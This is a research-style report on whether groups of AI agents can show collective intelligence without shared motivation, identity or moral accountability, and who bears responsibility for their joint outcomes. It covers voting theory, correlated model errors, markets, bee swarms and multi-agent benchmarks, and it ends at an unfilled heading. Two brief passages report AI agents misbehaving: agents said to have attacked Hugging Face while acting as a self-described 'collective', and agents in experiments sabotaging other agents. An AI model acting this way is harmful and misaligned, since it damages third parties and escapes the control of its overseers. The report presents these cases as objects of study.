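# Collective intelligence and responsibility in groups of agents without shared motivation, identity or moral accountability

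## The question and the terms it needs

Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group to solve problems better than its members do alone. Most research on it concerns people, and human groups rarely depend on a division of labour alone. Their members tend to care about a common goal, think of themselves as a "we" and answer to one another for what they do. Groups of AI programs now also split tasks, follow routines and produce outcomes that no single program produced. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls such groups a "partial organizational analogue" because they do this much as a firm does, but written instructions, stored memory, checking programs and access permissions sustain it instead of motivation, identity, trust and moral accountability.

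If Liu is right, it is worth asking which forms of collective intelligence ever needed shared motivation, identity and moral accountability, and what can replace them. It would also be unclear who is responsible for a joint outcome when no member of the group can be held accountable for it.

Part of Liu's claim is a premise, because Liu's studies compare ways of arranging agents and do not test whether an agent has motivation or an identity. Near the end of the paper, Liu writes more cautiously that these things "cannot be assumed" in agent groups, which is easier to defend. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face organised themselves into teams, called themselves a "collective" and in some cases made sacrifices for the larger cause. According to the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown,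 the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach objectives together. Such training could lead agents to say "we" without thinking of themselves as a group, or it could produce something closer to a real group identity, and their behaviour alone does not show which.

### Agents and how they combine

An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions. The AI agents in this report are mostly programs built on a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers give the model tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and connect the parts with code called scaffolding. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the program plans, acts, reads the result and acts again, with little human help.

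Each agent works from its own context, the text that its model can take into account at one time. An agent's findings are therefore unavailable to the others until they are shared. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, describes several ways to share them. Agents can exchange messages, either directly or through a router that delivers each message to the agents subscribed to its topic. They can read and write a shared store, such as a database or a folder of files. Or one agent can act as an orchestrator, which splits the task, assigns the pieces and merges the results. Each arrangement has its own weaknesses. Details tend to be lost as they pass through an orchestrator, and agents with a shared store may duplicate work or respond to one another's notes endlessly without making progress.

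Large groups mix these methods. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had one lead agent and 999 helpers write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, starting from 60 statements and some lemmas that an earlier project had proved. The lead had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database, and they completed the proof in 28.7 hours.

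Suppose a clinic uses a group of four agents to write a one-page dosing sheet for a drug that is new to its staff. A planner agent receives the request and splits it between two workers. One extracts the doses from the manufacturer's documentation, while the other searches the medical literature for dangerous combinations with other drugs. Each worker returns a short text, and the planner merges the two into a draft. A reviewer agent then checks the draft against a list: every number must have a source, every warning must name the other drug, and the sheet must cover both adults and children. If the draft fails, the reviewer returns it with a note on the fault, and the planner revises it. When the draft passes, it goes to a pharmacist for signature. All four agents may run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and the text they are given. Neither worker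 needs to be told that the other exists.

These four form an agent collective, meaning several agents whose actions or outputs combine into a joint result, whether or not they know of one another. The term also covers agents that do not have even an assigned goal in common. In *Worse Together*, for example, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied settings in which every agent serves a different user and the agents have to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order.

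### Three senses of collective intelligence

The plainest sense concerns a single result: the group does better than its best member would have done alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write this as

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > maxᵢ fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces on task x in isolation, g is what the group produces, and I is the structure of interaction among the agents. The clinic's four agents pass if their sheet is better than the best sheet any one of them would have written. Li and colleagues add that the group must manage this without a hierarchy or protocol laid down in advance, because they study a social platform where agents interact as they please. That condition would rule out the clinic's group however good its sheets were, and the inequality makes sense without it.

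A harder version of the same test accounts for how much computation the group uses. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that groups of agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text in which models read and write) as a single agent on an equivalent task, so a group may win simply by using more. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares a group with independent agents that have the same token budget, and counts a group as collectively intelligent in the strongest sense only if it exceeds "pass@n", the chance that at least one of n separate attempts is right. If one agent solves half of all problems and its attempts are independent of one another, four attempts include a correct answer 1 − 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 94 percent. A group of four such agents that solves 80 percent does much better than any member alone, but worse than someone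 who ran the four separately and could always recognise the right answer. To exceed pass@n, a group has to reach answers that none of its members would have reached alone, which can happen when each holds a different piece of the decisive evidence.

The psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues gave the term a second sense, a general ability across many tasks. They found that a single statistical factor predicts how well human groups do on different kinds of work, and called it c by analogy with the g of individual intelligence testing. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (Bingley, Haslam and Wiles, 2024) cites a figure of 43 percent for the share of performance that c accounted for. A group can be intelligent in the first sense and lack this general ability, as the clinic's four agents would if they wrote excellent dosing sheets but failed at every other task.

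In the third sense, the intelligence belongs to the group as a thinker in its own right. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) defines a group agent as an organised collective that is itself a goal-directed agent, over and above its members. It has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. List's examples are corporations, courts and universities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that future AI agents could also form group agents, such as fully automated corporations whose beliefs and goals differ from those of the programs inside them.

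The answer to whether collective intelligence needs the social supports can differ across the three senses. In the first sense, the supports can matter only by improving the group's output, because the inequality compares outputs and has no term for attitudes. They appear to matter more in the second sense, since Woolley and colleagues found that the general factor in human groups depends more on members' social sensitivity and the structure of their interaction than on individual ability. A group facing tasks nobody planned for plausibly does better with members who care how things turn out, because no one has written instructions for those tasks. But the correlation comes from humans, and some other mechanism might produce the same breadth in programs. In the third sense, the answer depends on the philosophical question of whether a group can have a goal of its own if none of its members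 shares that goal or thinks of the group as "us".

### The three supports

Shared motivation is the members' own concern for a common goal. This is stronger than having an assigned goal, but the word "motivation" can refer to either. By List's definition, every agent has motivational states, and even a thermostat can count as having one, because something in it encodes its target temperature. All four of the clinic's agents have goals in that sense, and the goals fit together because the clinic set them in its request. But having these goals doesn't establish that any of the four cares whether patients receive the right dose.

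Members of a group have a shared identity when they think of themselves as a "we" whose success counts as their own. Bingley and colleagues describe people who see one another as parts of the same higher-level "self", which changes what self-interest means for them. They measure this separately from whether the members' goals align, which is useful because people can have one without the other. Strangers bailing out a sinking boat want the same thing but may feel no bond. A researcher may identify strongly with a close-knit laboratory and still want first authorship on papers for which the laboratory spreads the credit evenly.

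Moral accountability means being a fitting target of demands, blame and sanction, and being able to recognise them as justified. Functional accountability consists only of checks, records and penalties that change behaviour, whether or not anyone recognises them as justified. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that AI agents enter interactions with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, and that an operator can copy or repurpose them at will. These are mostly gaps in functional accountability, and engineers could fill some of them, for instance with a lasting public record of each agent's conduct. Such a record might make an agent more reliable without making it a fitting target of blame. In the paper's experiments, some agents that had sabotaged others later wrote apologies, but it is unclear whether they recognised any demand or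 blame as justified or only produced the text that people produce in such situations.

Trust, the remaining item on Liu's list, depends heavily on these three. People trust colleagues partly because those colleagues care about the work, belong to the same group or would have to answer for a betrayal.

### Causes and constituents

The claim that collective intelligence "needs" one of these supports can be read in two ways. On the causal reading, the support helps produce good group performance, as practice helps produce good chess. On the constitutive reading, the support is part of what collective intelligence is, as following the rules is part of what playing chess is. Only a causal support could have a substitute. Players might find another way to get good at chess besides practice, but if they ignore the rules, they are playing some other game.

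Bingley and colleagues write that group dynamics affect collective intelligence but "do not define it"; a group can have it purely because of how its members behave. They also introduce a narrower notion, "socially-minded intelligence". A group has this to the extent that its members can switch between acting as individuals, as a subgroup and as the whole group, as the situation demands. It requires members to perceive and think as group members as well as act like them. If the clinic's agents lack a group perspective, they lack socially-minded intelligence by definition, however well they divide the labour.

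Under the causal reading, other mechanisms could replace human motives. A human reviewer may check a dosing sheet carefully because she cares about patients or fears disgrace. If her care matters only because it catches errors, a good checklist and an independent second reading might catch them too. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) takes this approach to agent groups. It distinguishes strengthening the individual reasoner from changing the structure through which agents observe and report, and it borrows failure patterns from research on human groups without assuming that programs share human psychology. Experiments can then test whether a replacement works.

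Constitutive claims have to be judged differently. Anyone can define collective intelligence so that it requires shared identity, but doing so doesn't show how well groups without it perform. The claim matters only if the narrower concept captures something important that the broader one misses. Bingley and colleagues argue that it captures flexibility, because a group whose members always act as one bloc may reach some goals, but not those that require a few members to break away.

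### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the clinic's sheet contains a mistake. The manufacturer states the dose per kilogram of body weight, but the first worker reports it as a fixed amount per patient. The reviewer approves the draft because the number has a source. The pharmacist, who has signed dozens of correct sheets, signs this one too, and a patient falls ill. Who is responsible?

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats responsibility as a relation between an actor and an occurrence, and distinguishes several kinds. Causal responsibility is causation. The worker's misreading, the reviewer's narrow checklist and the pharmacist's signature all contributed to the harm. A storm can also be causally responsible for a flood. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classification to AI, notes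 that causal responsibility is generally necessary for moral responsibility but never enough. List adds that the actor must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and be guided by them, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and have control over the choice.

Accountability is a duty to answer when others demand an explanation. The pharmacist may owe the patient's family an account of what happened even if she did nothing blameworthy. Liability is a legal duty to pay or repair, and it can exist without blame. The law can make an employer pay for an employee's mistake even if the employer had no part in causing it, and the clinic might owe compensation even if all its staff behaved reasonably.

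There is dispute over where an AI program fits among these. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* assumes that an AI system cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. List sees no conceptual reason why a sufficiently sophisticated robot could not one day meet the conditions for moral responsibility. Both positions are compatible with the view that the clinic's four agents do not meet those conditions now. If the pharmacist and the clinic's managers are also not to blame, the case may be a responsibility gap, where blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it.

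None of this depends on how intelligent the group is. List points out that people do not blame many animals that pursue goals systematically, because those animals cannot judge what is right or wrong. A group of agents could likewise outperform every one of its members and contain nobody to blame. A committee of careless adults, by contrast, can do worse than its best member would have done alone, with every person on it at fault. So evidence that a checklist can replace a reviewer's conscience in catching errors does not settle who should answer for the errors that get through.

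The two questions are most closely related in the case of group agents, since a collective must be an agent of some kind before it can itself bear responsibility. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares corporations with AI systems for this reason. Both are non-human, goal-directed agents that make a difference to the social world, and one can ask whether humans are always responsible for what these agents do. Even for group agents, answering one question does not answer the other, because a group with its own beliefs and goals might still be unable to judge whether what it does is right.

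## How groups can be intelligent with no common aim

Some groups reach good results although no member is aiming for them. Voters can collectively reach the right answer when each is paid to answer, and traders can distribute goods well when each pursues only her own financial interest. These groups test the causal reading of the claim that collective intelligence needs shared motivation, shared identity and moral accountability, because if a group does well at a task without these, the task did not require them.

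### Voting

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions: every member votes for exactly one option, all members have the same chance p of being right, p is above one half, and the votes are statistically independent. For an odd number of members n, the chance that the majority is right is then

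P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. This chance rises as the group grows, and it approaches certainty. With eleven members who are each right 60 percent of the time, the sum runs from six correct votes to eleven and comes to about 75 percent. With 101 such members it is about 98 percent. The group beats every member because the members' mistakes fall on different questions, where the others usually outvote them.

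Members' motives affect the result only by changing p, each member's chance of voting correctly, or the independence of the votes. A correct vote counts the same whether the member is voting for money or cares about the verdict. If members have reasons to mislead, or if most people misjudge the question, p can fall below one half, and adding members then makes a correct majority less likely. Eleven members who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority only about 25 percent of the time.

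Independence is harder to secure than competence. Suppose that on half the questions all eleven members share one answer, perhaps because they learned it from the same textbook, and that this answer is also right 60 percent of the time. On those questions the eleven votes count as only one, which lowers the majority's overall accuracy to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 75, or about 68 percent. Adding members can raise it to at most 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 percent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, the error rate of its majority vote approaches the probability that some shared cause pushes the members' chance of being right below one half. In the example that probability is 20 percent. Shared causes that never push that chance below one half only slow the group's improvement.

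Majority voting can also be the wrong rule when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. In a talk summarised in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), James Marshall of the University of Sheffield gave the example of meerkats that post sentinels while they forage. A false alarm briefly interrupts their feeding, but a missed predator can kill one of them, so it makes sense to flee even if most sentinels have seen nothing. Marshall showed that a suitable quorum (the number of votes needed to trigger a decision) keeps such a group at least as accurate as its average member, which a simple majority does not guarantee.

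### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how far language models fall short of independence. A common yardstick is the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two members' errors. The eleven voters who share half their answers have a φ of 0.5, so they are worth about 1.8 independent voters. As a group grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

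In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority label from a hundred people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent expected from independent voters with the same individual error patterns. The best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time, and on two further sets of questions the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent.

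Some questions are hard for everyone, which would produce correlated errors even if the models were not otherwise alike. Kohli allowed for this by simulating independent votes separately at three levels of difficulty, and difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall. Mixing models from different companies helped little, since the two models in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. By comparison, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This comparison is rough because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the pooled human answers, which also supplied the answer key.

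An earlier and larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Having the same developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so using better models will not necessarily make a group's votes more independent.

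Newer tests show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models with their own majority vote. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so voting often discarded a correct answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Someone would need an answer key, however, to know which model is best and follow it instead of the vote.

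Choosing models that put text together differently might reduce the errors they share. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored how often each pair shared a wrong answer, with 0 for chance and 1 for the maximum. They also measured how similarly each pair put ordinary text together, using how much a compression program saves when it compresses the two models' texts together, after correcting for how often each character occurs. The error score fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, which is still above chance. Similarity in meaning did not predict the score, which was about 0.14 both for the pairs whose texts were closest in meaning and for those furthest apart. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group chosen for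 differences in how its members put text together votes more accurately.

For the clinic with the dosing sheet, eight more reviewer agents would therefore add much less safety than one would expect from their number, even if each ran on a different company's model. A misreading that looks plausible to one reviewer will probably look plausible to most of the others.

### Averaging

If the answer is a number, a group can average its guesses instead of voting. Call the true value θ, the guesses x₁ to xₙ, and their mean c. The diversity prediction theorem states that

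(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − c)²

When a group's guess is the mean of its members' guesses, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. This follows from writing each member's error as xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ), where xᵢ is the member's guess, c is the group's guess and θ is the true value, then squaring both sides and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

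Suppose three people guess 80, 100 and 150 for a quantity whose true value is 100. Their mean is 110, so the squared group error is 100. The squared individual errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average about 967. The squared distances from the mean are 900, 100 and 1,600, which average about 867. The difference between these averages is 100, which equals the squared group error, as the theorem requires.

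No one in this group has to want an accurate average, or even know that there will be one. But the theorem guarantees only that the mean's squared error is no larger than the average squared error of the members. It doesn't guarantee that the mean is as accurate as the best member. In the example, the second person was exactly right and the group was off by 10, so the group fails the simplest test of collective intelligence, which is to do better than its best member.

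More diversity does not always help. If the third person guesses 180 instead of 150, the variance more than doubles, to about 1,867, but the group's error also doubles, from 10 to 20, because the average squared error of the individual guesses grows even faster. Diversity is useful when members err in opposite directions. If all three original guesses were 50 higher, the variance would stay the same but the mean would be off by 60, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If copies of one language model give nearly identical guesses, there is almost no variance to subtract, so their average is hardly better than a single guess.

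### Markets with random traders

Votes and averages combine answers to a shared question, while a market combines private facts about what a good is worth to each buyer and what it costs each seller. In a continuous double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices whenever they like, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Economists measure the market's efficiency as the total gain from all trades (for each trade, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost) as a share of the largest gain possible.

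In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in such an auction with programs that bid at random. Some programs could bid any amount, while others had a budget constraint that kept buyers from paying more than the good was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their cost. The constraint alone raised efficiency close to 100 percent. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

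Suppose two buyers value a unit at $10 and $6, and two sellers can supply one at $4 and $8. The largest possible gain is $6, from a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $4 seller. Without the restriction, the $6 buyer may then buy from the $8 seller, and the two lose $2 between them. The restriction blocks that trade, but it still permits a mismatch in which the $10 buyer deals with the $8 seller and the $6 buyer with the $4 seller, for a total gain of only $4. But a buyer who values the good more can bid higher, so she tends to trade first, and with the cheaper seller.

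In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that Gode and Sunder's rule is not a budget constraint. A real budget constraint stops a buyer from bidding more money than she has. Gode and Sunder's version also assumes that she never has more money than the good is worth to her, which a market could enforce only by questioning buyers, searching them and confiscating their spare cash. The rule actually describes a trader who refuses to trade at a loss, which economists call individual rationality. Random traders reach efficient outcomes only when they have this trait, so Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the result depends on the traders' behaviour and not only on the auction's rules.

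They also deny Gode and Sunder's claim that prices in these markets settle. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 with the constrained random traders, 1.70 with human traders, and 1.74 in a simple model whose traders learn from earlier bids. Stable prices therefore seem to require some learning, though not much.

The objection shows that a market needs some rationality, but not that traders need a common aim, because a trader who refuses to lose money is protecting only herself. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly concludes that the random traders improve their own position without maximising it. The rule against trading at a loss is also easier to enforce among programs than in a human crowd, because an operator can give each agent a limit price and block any bid beyond it.

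Markets can also harm people who take no part in them, even if the traders are better. Gjerstad and Shachat cite a 1975 proof by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter that random but individually rational trading leads to an efficient outcome, but the proof assumes that trades do not affect outsiders. If a factory's smoke harms neighbours who are not bidding, the market can score 100 percent for efficiency and still leave them worse off.

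### How honeybees choose a nest

In late spring a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and the swarm hangs from a branch while several hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006) describes how they choose one. A scout that has found a cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and length indicate the site's direction and distance. She may dance 100 circuits or more for an excellent site and about a dozen for a mediocre one. Each time she returns from another visit, she dances about 15 fewer circuits. A scout that starts at 90 circuits performs 315 in all, while one that starts at 30 performs 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total. Bees that follow a dance inspect the site themselves before they dance for it.

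Scouts also interrupt one another's dances with stop signals, brief vibrations delivered with a butt of the head. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the visitors to each with a different colour. While the swarm was still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and only 24 from scouts of their own. In a mathematical model of the process, a swarm with too few stop signals stays deadlocked between equal sites. With enough signals, it settles on one at random, and when one site is sufficiently better, it settles on that one.

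The choice becomes final when a quorum of roughly 15 scouts is present at one site. The scouts then return to the swarm and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles. When researchers put five boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them, swarms took off after an average of 442 minutes instead of 196. The method is also accurate. Given four mediocre boxes and one excellent one, nearly all swarms chose the excellent box, although scouts never found it first.

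List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, simulated 200 scouts and five sites to find out why this works. The chance that an idle scout visits site j is

pⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ

where πⱼ is her chance of finding it unaided, fⱼ is the share of scouts dancing for it, and λ is the weight of the dances. With λ at 0.8, the best site won clearly in 246 of 250 runs. With λ at 0.2 it did so in only 11, and almost all the other runs ended without a clear winner. When scouts copied dances without judging the site for themselves, support could snowball for a bad one, and in one run it went to the second worst of the five. The scouts have to influence where the others look and leave them to judge what they find.

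### Alignment from outside the members

These groups may only appear to lack a common aim, because something outside the members has aligned them. This is plainly true of bees. The biologist Anna Dornhaus, in the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, pointed out that natural selection appears to have shaped the waggle dance for the success of the whole hive. Consistent with this, the quorum that best balances speed and accuracy in one model is 15 to 20 bees, close to the 10 to 20 that researchers observe. Engineers can also align a group's members. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (Reina, Valentini and colleagues, 2015) turns the bees' method into guidelines for building artificial agents, whose designer decides what counts as a good choice. Votes and averages likewise need someone to pose the question and combine the answers, and an auction needs rules.

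The objection is right about the source of the alignment, but it implies that the members need not supply it. A substitute for shared motivation would have to be something like a rule, a design or a history of selection that makes the members' separate actions work together. The market is the clearest case, since its traders have opposed interests and the auction's rules do not give them a shared one. The bees are weaker evidence, because evolution has removed most of the conflicts of interest that human groups have to manage.

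These cases show that a group can outperform its members without shared motivation, identity or moral accountability, at least when the task and the standard of success are set beforehand. They give no evidence that such a group would do well across many tasks. Coordination without a common aim can also fail when conditions change. Ants find food by following one another's scent trails, and if a trail forms a loop, they may walk in a circle until they starve. A person following others to find food would have a reason to leave the line.

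## What tests of AI agent groups show

Condorcet's juries, auctions and bee swarms are each good at one kind of task. To test for general ability, psychologists give many groups the same varied set of tasks. Researchers have now done the same with groups of AI agents. Others have compared groups of agents with a single agent, which tests more directly whether a group is worth having.

### General ability in human groups

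The method comes from intelligence testing. The researcher rescales the scores so that every task has the same average and spread, then calculates how strongly each pair of tasks correlates across the groups. If groups that write well also tend to calculate well, writing and calculating correlate positively. Factor analysis looks for a single underlying quantity that could account for as much of this common variation as possible. It gives each task a loading, which measures how closely scores on that task follow the underlying quantity. A group's score on the factor is then a weighted average,

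cⱼ = Σ wᵢsᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢⱼ is group j's rescaled score on task i, and wᵢ is the loading of task i.

The share of variance that such a factor explains depends on the correlations between tasks. If every pair among k tasks has the same correlation r, the leading component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. For five unrelated tasks this is 20 percent, because each task contributes a fifth of the variance. For five tasks with a correlation of 0.28 it is about 42 percent, so even modest correlations can produce a factor that looks strong.

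Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, applied this method to 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups brainstormed uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles, debated moral questions, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text against the clock. The factor explained about 43 percent of the variance and predicted how well groups later did at computer draughts (a correlation of 0.52) and an architectural design task (0.28). It correlated weakly with the members' average intelligence (about 0.15). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions (social sensitivity) and if they took turns evenly in conversation. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, review the results and the dispute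 that followed.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, and was about twice as important as individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) used a dataset of the same size and found that the data fit better with a more complicated model, in which the general ability has collective memory, attention and reasoning as its three components.

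Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from six studies and found that the collective intelligence factor explained little of the variation in performance. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), replying in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, describe the criticism as a claim that there is not yet enough evidence for such a factor. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, accept that some groups are generally better than others but attribute this to their members' intelligence. According to *High-performing teams*, members' average IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups in Bates and Gupta's studies. Bates and Gupta also found no significant effect of social sensitivity or turn-taking. The successful replications have come largely from Woolley and her collaborators, while independent teams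 have had mixed results.

Blanchard and colleagues' own experiment mostly supports Bates and Gupta. They gave 105 pairs of people three reasoning tests with definite right answers, and the members' intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's collective score. Some of that correlation is to be expected, because one of the three tests was a parallel form of the test used to measure individual intelligence. When they considered all the predictors together, intelligence and confidence mattered about equally, social sensitivity mattered somewhat less, and turn-taking had no detectable effect. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that coordination may matter more for open-ended tasks, such as planning the shopping trip, which their experiment left out.

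Even if Woolley and colleagues are right, we can learn little from their findings about shared motivation, shared identity or moral accountability. Social sensitivity is a skill, and a con artist may have plenty of it without caring about others. Turn-taking could come from a chairperson's rule as easily as from mutual respect.

### The same factor in groups of agents

In *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 108 groups of three, five or eight agents from eight language models. Each group used either one model or a mixture. Each agent answered a question alone, read the answers of the agents it was connected to, and revised its own. After two or three rounds, the group's final answer combined those of its members. The tasks covered general knowledge, mathematics, chess moves, programming and writing.

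Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.28 in human groups. A single factor explained 66.3 percent of the variance, and the next explained 18.7 percent. The simple formula gives 64 percent from the average correlation alone, so the first factor's share is high because these models' scores on different tasks were closely related. The correlation was 0.85 between programming and mathematics but only 0.09 between chess and writing. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the factor from four tasks and used it to predict scores on the fifth, the correlation exceeded 0.8 for three of the tasks and was around 0.5 for the other two.

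They also looked for features of a group that predict its general score. The best predictor was "skill congruence", which is high when the most able agents have the most connections to others. It accounted for more than half of the total weight in their predictive model, and the members' average ability accounted for 37 percent. Group size hardly mattered. In one case, a group with better-placed connections scored 108.4, while a group that had a much stronger model in place of a weak one scored 98.8 and cost 75 percent more to run.

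Matching effort to skill also predicts success in human groups, but it can be socially awkward because weaker members have to step back and stronger ones have to take on more. Zhou and colleagues achieved it by choosing which agents could read which answers. These connections determined how much influence each agent had, so the agents did not need to be modest or care about the group's result.

A strong factor does not show that any of these groups did better than its best member. If every group scored ten points below its best member on every task, the correlations between tasks would be the same as for the best members' scores, so a strong factor could still appear. Zhou and colleagues rescale the scores to an average of 100, which removes the information that would show such a gap. Bates and Gupta's objection also applies, because the eight models differed widely in ability and a group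 of strong models will tend to beat a group of weak ones at almost any task.

All eight models are also old, dating from 2024 or earlier. They include GPT-3.5, a descendant of the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Placing the most capable agent at the centre may matter less in a group whose members are all very capable.

### Groups compared with a single agent

Li and colleagues compared a group of agents with individual agents on MoltBook, a social platform with more than two million AI agents. They had planted agents post 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems. 98.4 percent of the questions received no comments. A correct answer appeared in the comments on 0.19 percent of the questions, whereas GPT-5.2 alone answered 7.0 percent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 15.7 percent correctly.

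This result mostly reflects how often agents didn't reply. On the 35 questions that drew comments, the discussion reached the right answer 3 times, compared with 5 for GPT-5.2 and 7 for Claude, but such small numbers are weak evidence about the quality of discussion. Li and colleagues then tried arithmetic problems whose facts were scattered over several comments. Agents ignored 93 of the 103 problems, but 11 of their 12 attempts were correct. Even among 50 posts that only asked for the next number in a counting sequence, 35 received no reply.

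The experiment did not test whether the agents lacked the motives that often lead people to answer on a human forum, such as caring about the question or wanting to be known as helpful. An agent may not have responded to a post because it never came across it, or because its owner had set it up to do something else. Nobody had assigned the questions to these agents as a task. Assigning them is the simplest remedy, and most designers of agent groups use it.

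In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested groups that did have an assigned task. They compared 260 combinations of model, task and group structure while holding the instructions, tools and computing budget constant. A single agent had the whole budget. Groups divided it among agents that worked separately, debated with one another, reported to an orchestrator, or reported to an orchestrator and also sent each other some direct messages. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes these structures in detail.

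The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 0.35 on average and a group with an orchestrator scored 0.63, about 81 percent higher. Every group structure beat the single agent by at least 57 percent. One agent could search company filings while others looked for news. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every group structure did worse than the single agent, by between 39 and 70 percent. To make a stone wall, a single agent took three steps, looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary, and it used its budget on messages. On repairing software, groups did between 2 and 15 percent worse than one agent.

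The best predictor of whether a group would help was how well the single agent already did. Above a success rate of about 45 percent, adding agents usually failed to improve results or made them worse. On two further sets of tasks, this threshold correctly predicted in 94 percent of cases whether a group would help. Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. In one exception, on office tasks, the single agent scored 0.63 and a group of debating agents scored slightly higher, at 0.66. The threshold also implies that a group can stop being useful as models improve, because a single agent will do well enough alone. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, so single agents may now exceed the threshold on some of the tasks where groups helped.

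Groups also differed in how well they contained mistakes. Separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and agents with an orchestrator 4.4 times, on a measure based on the extra work that coordination failures caused. The effect on results was much smaller, with groups failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Unlike Condorcet's voters, the separate agents did not vote. A program joined their answers without comparing them, so one agent's error could pass straight into the group's answer.

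### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

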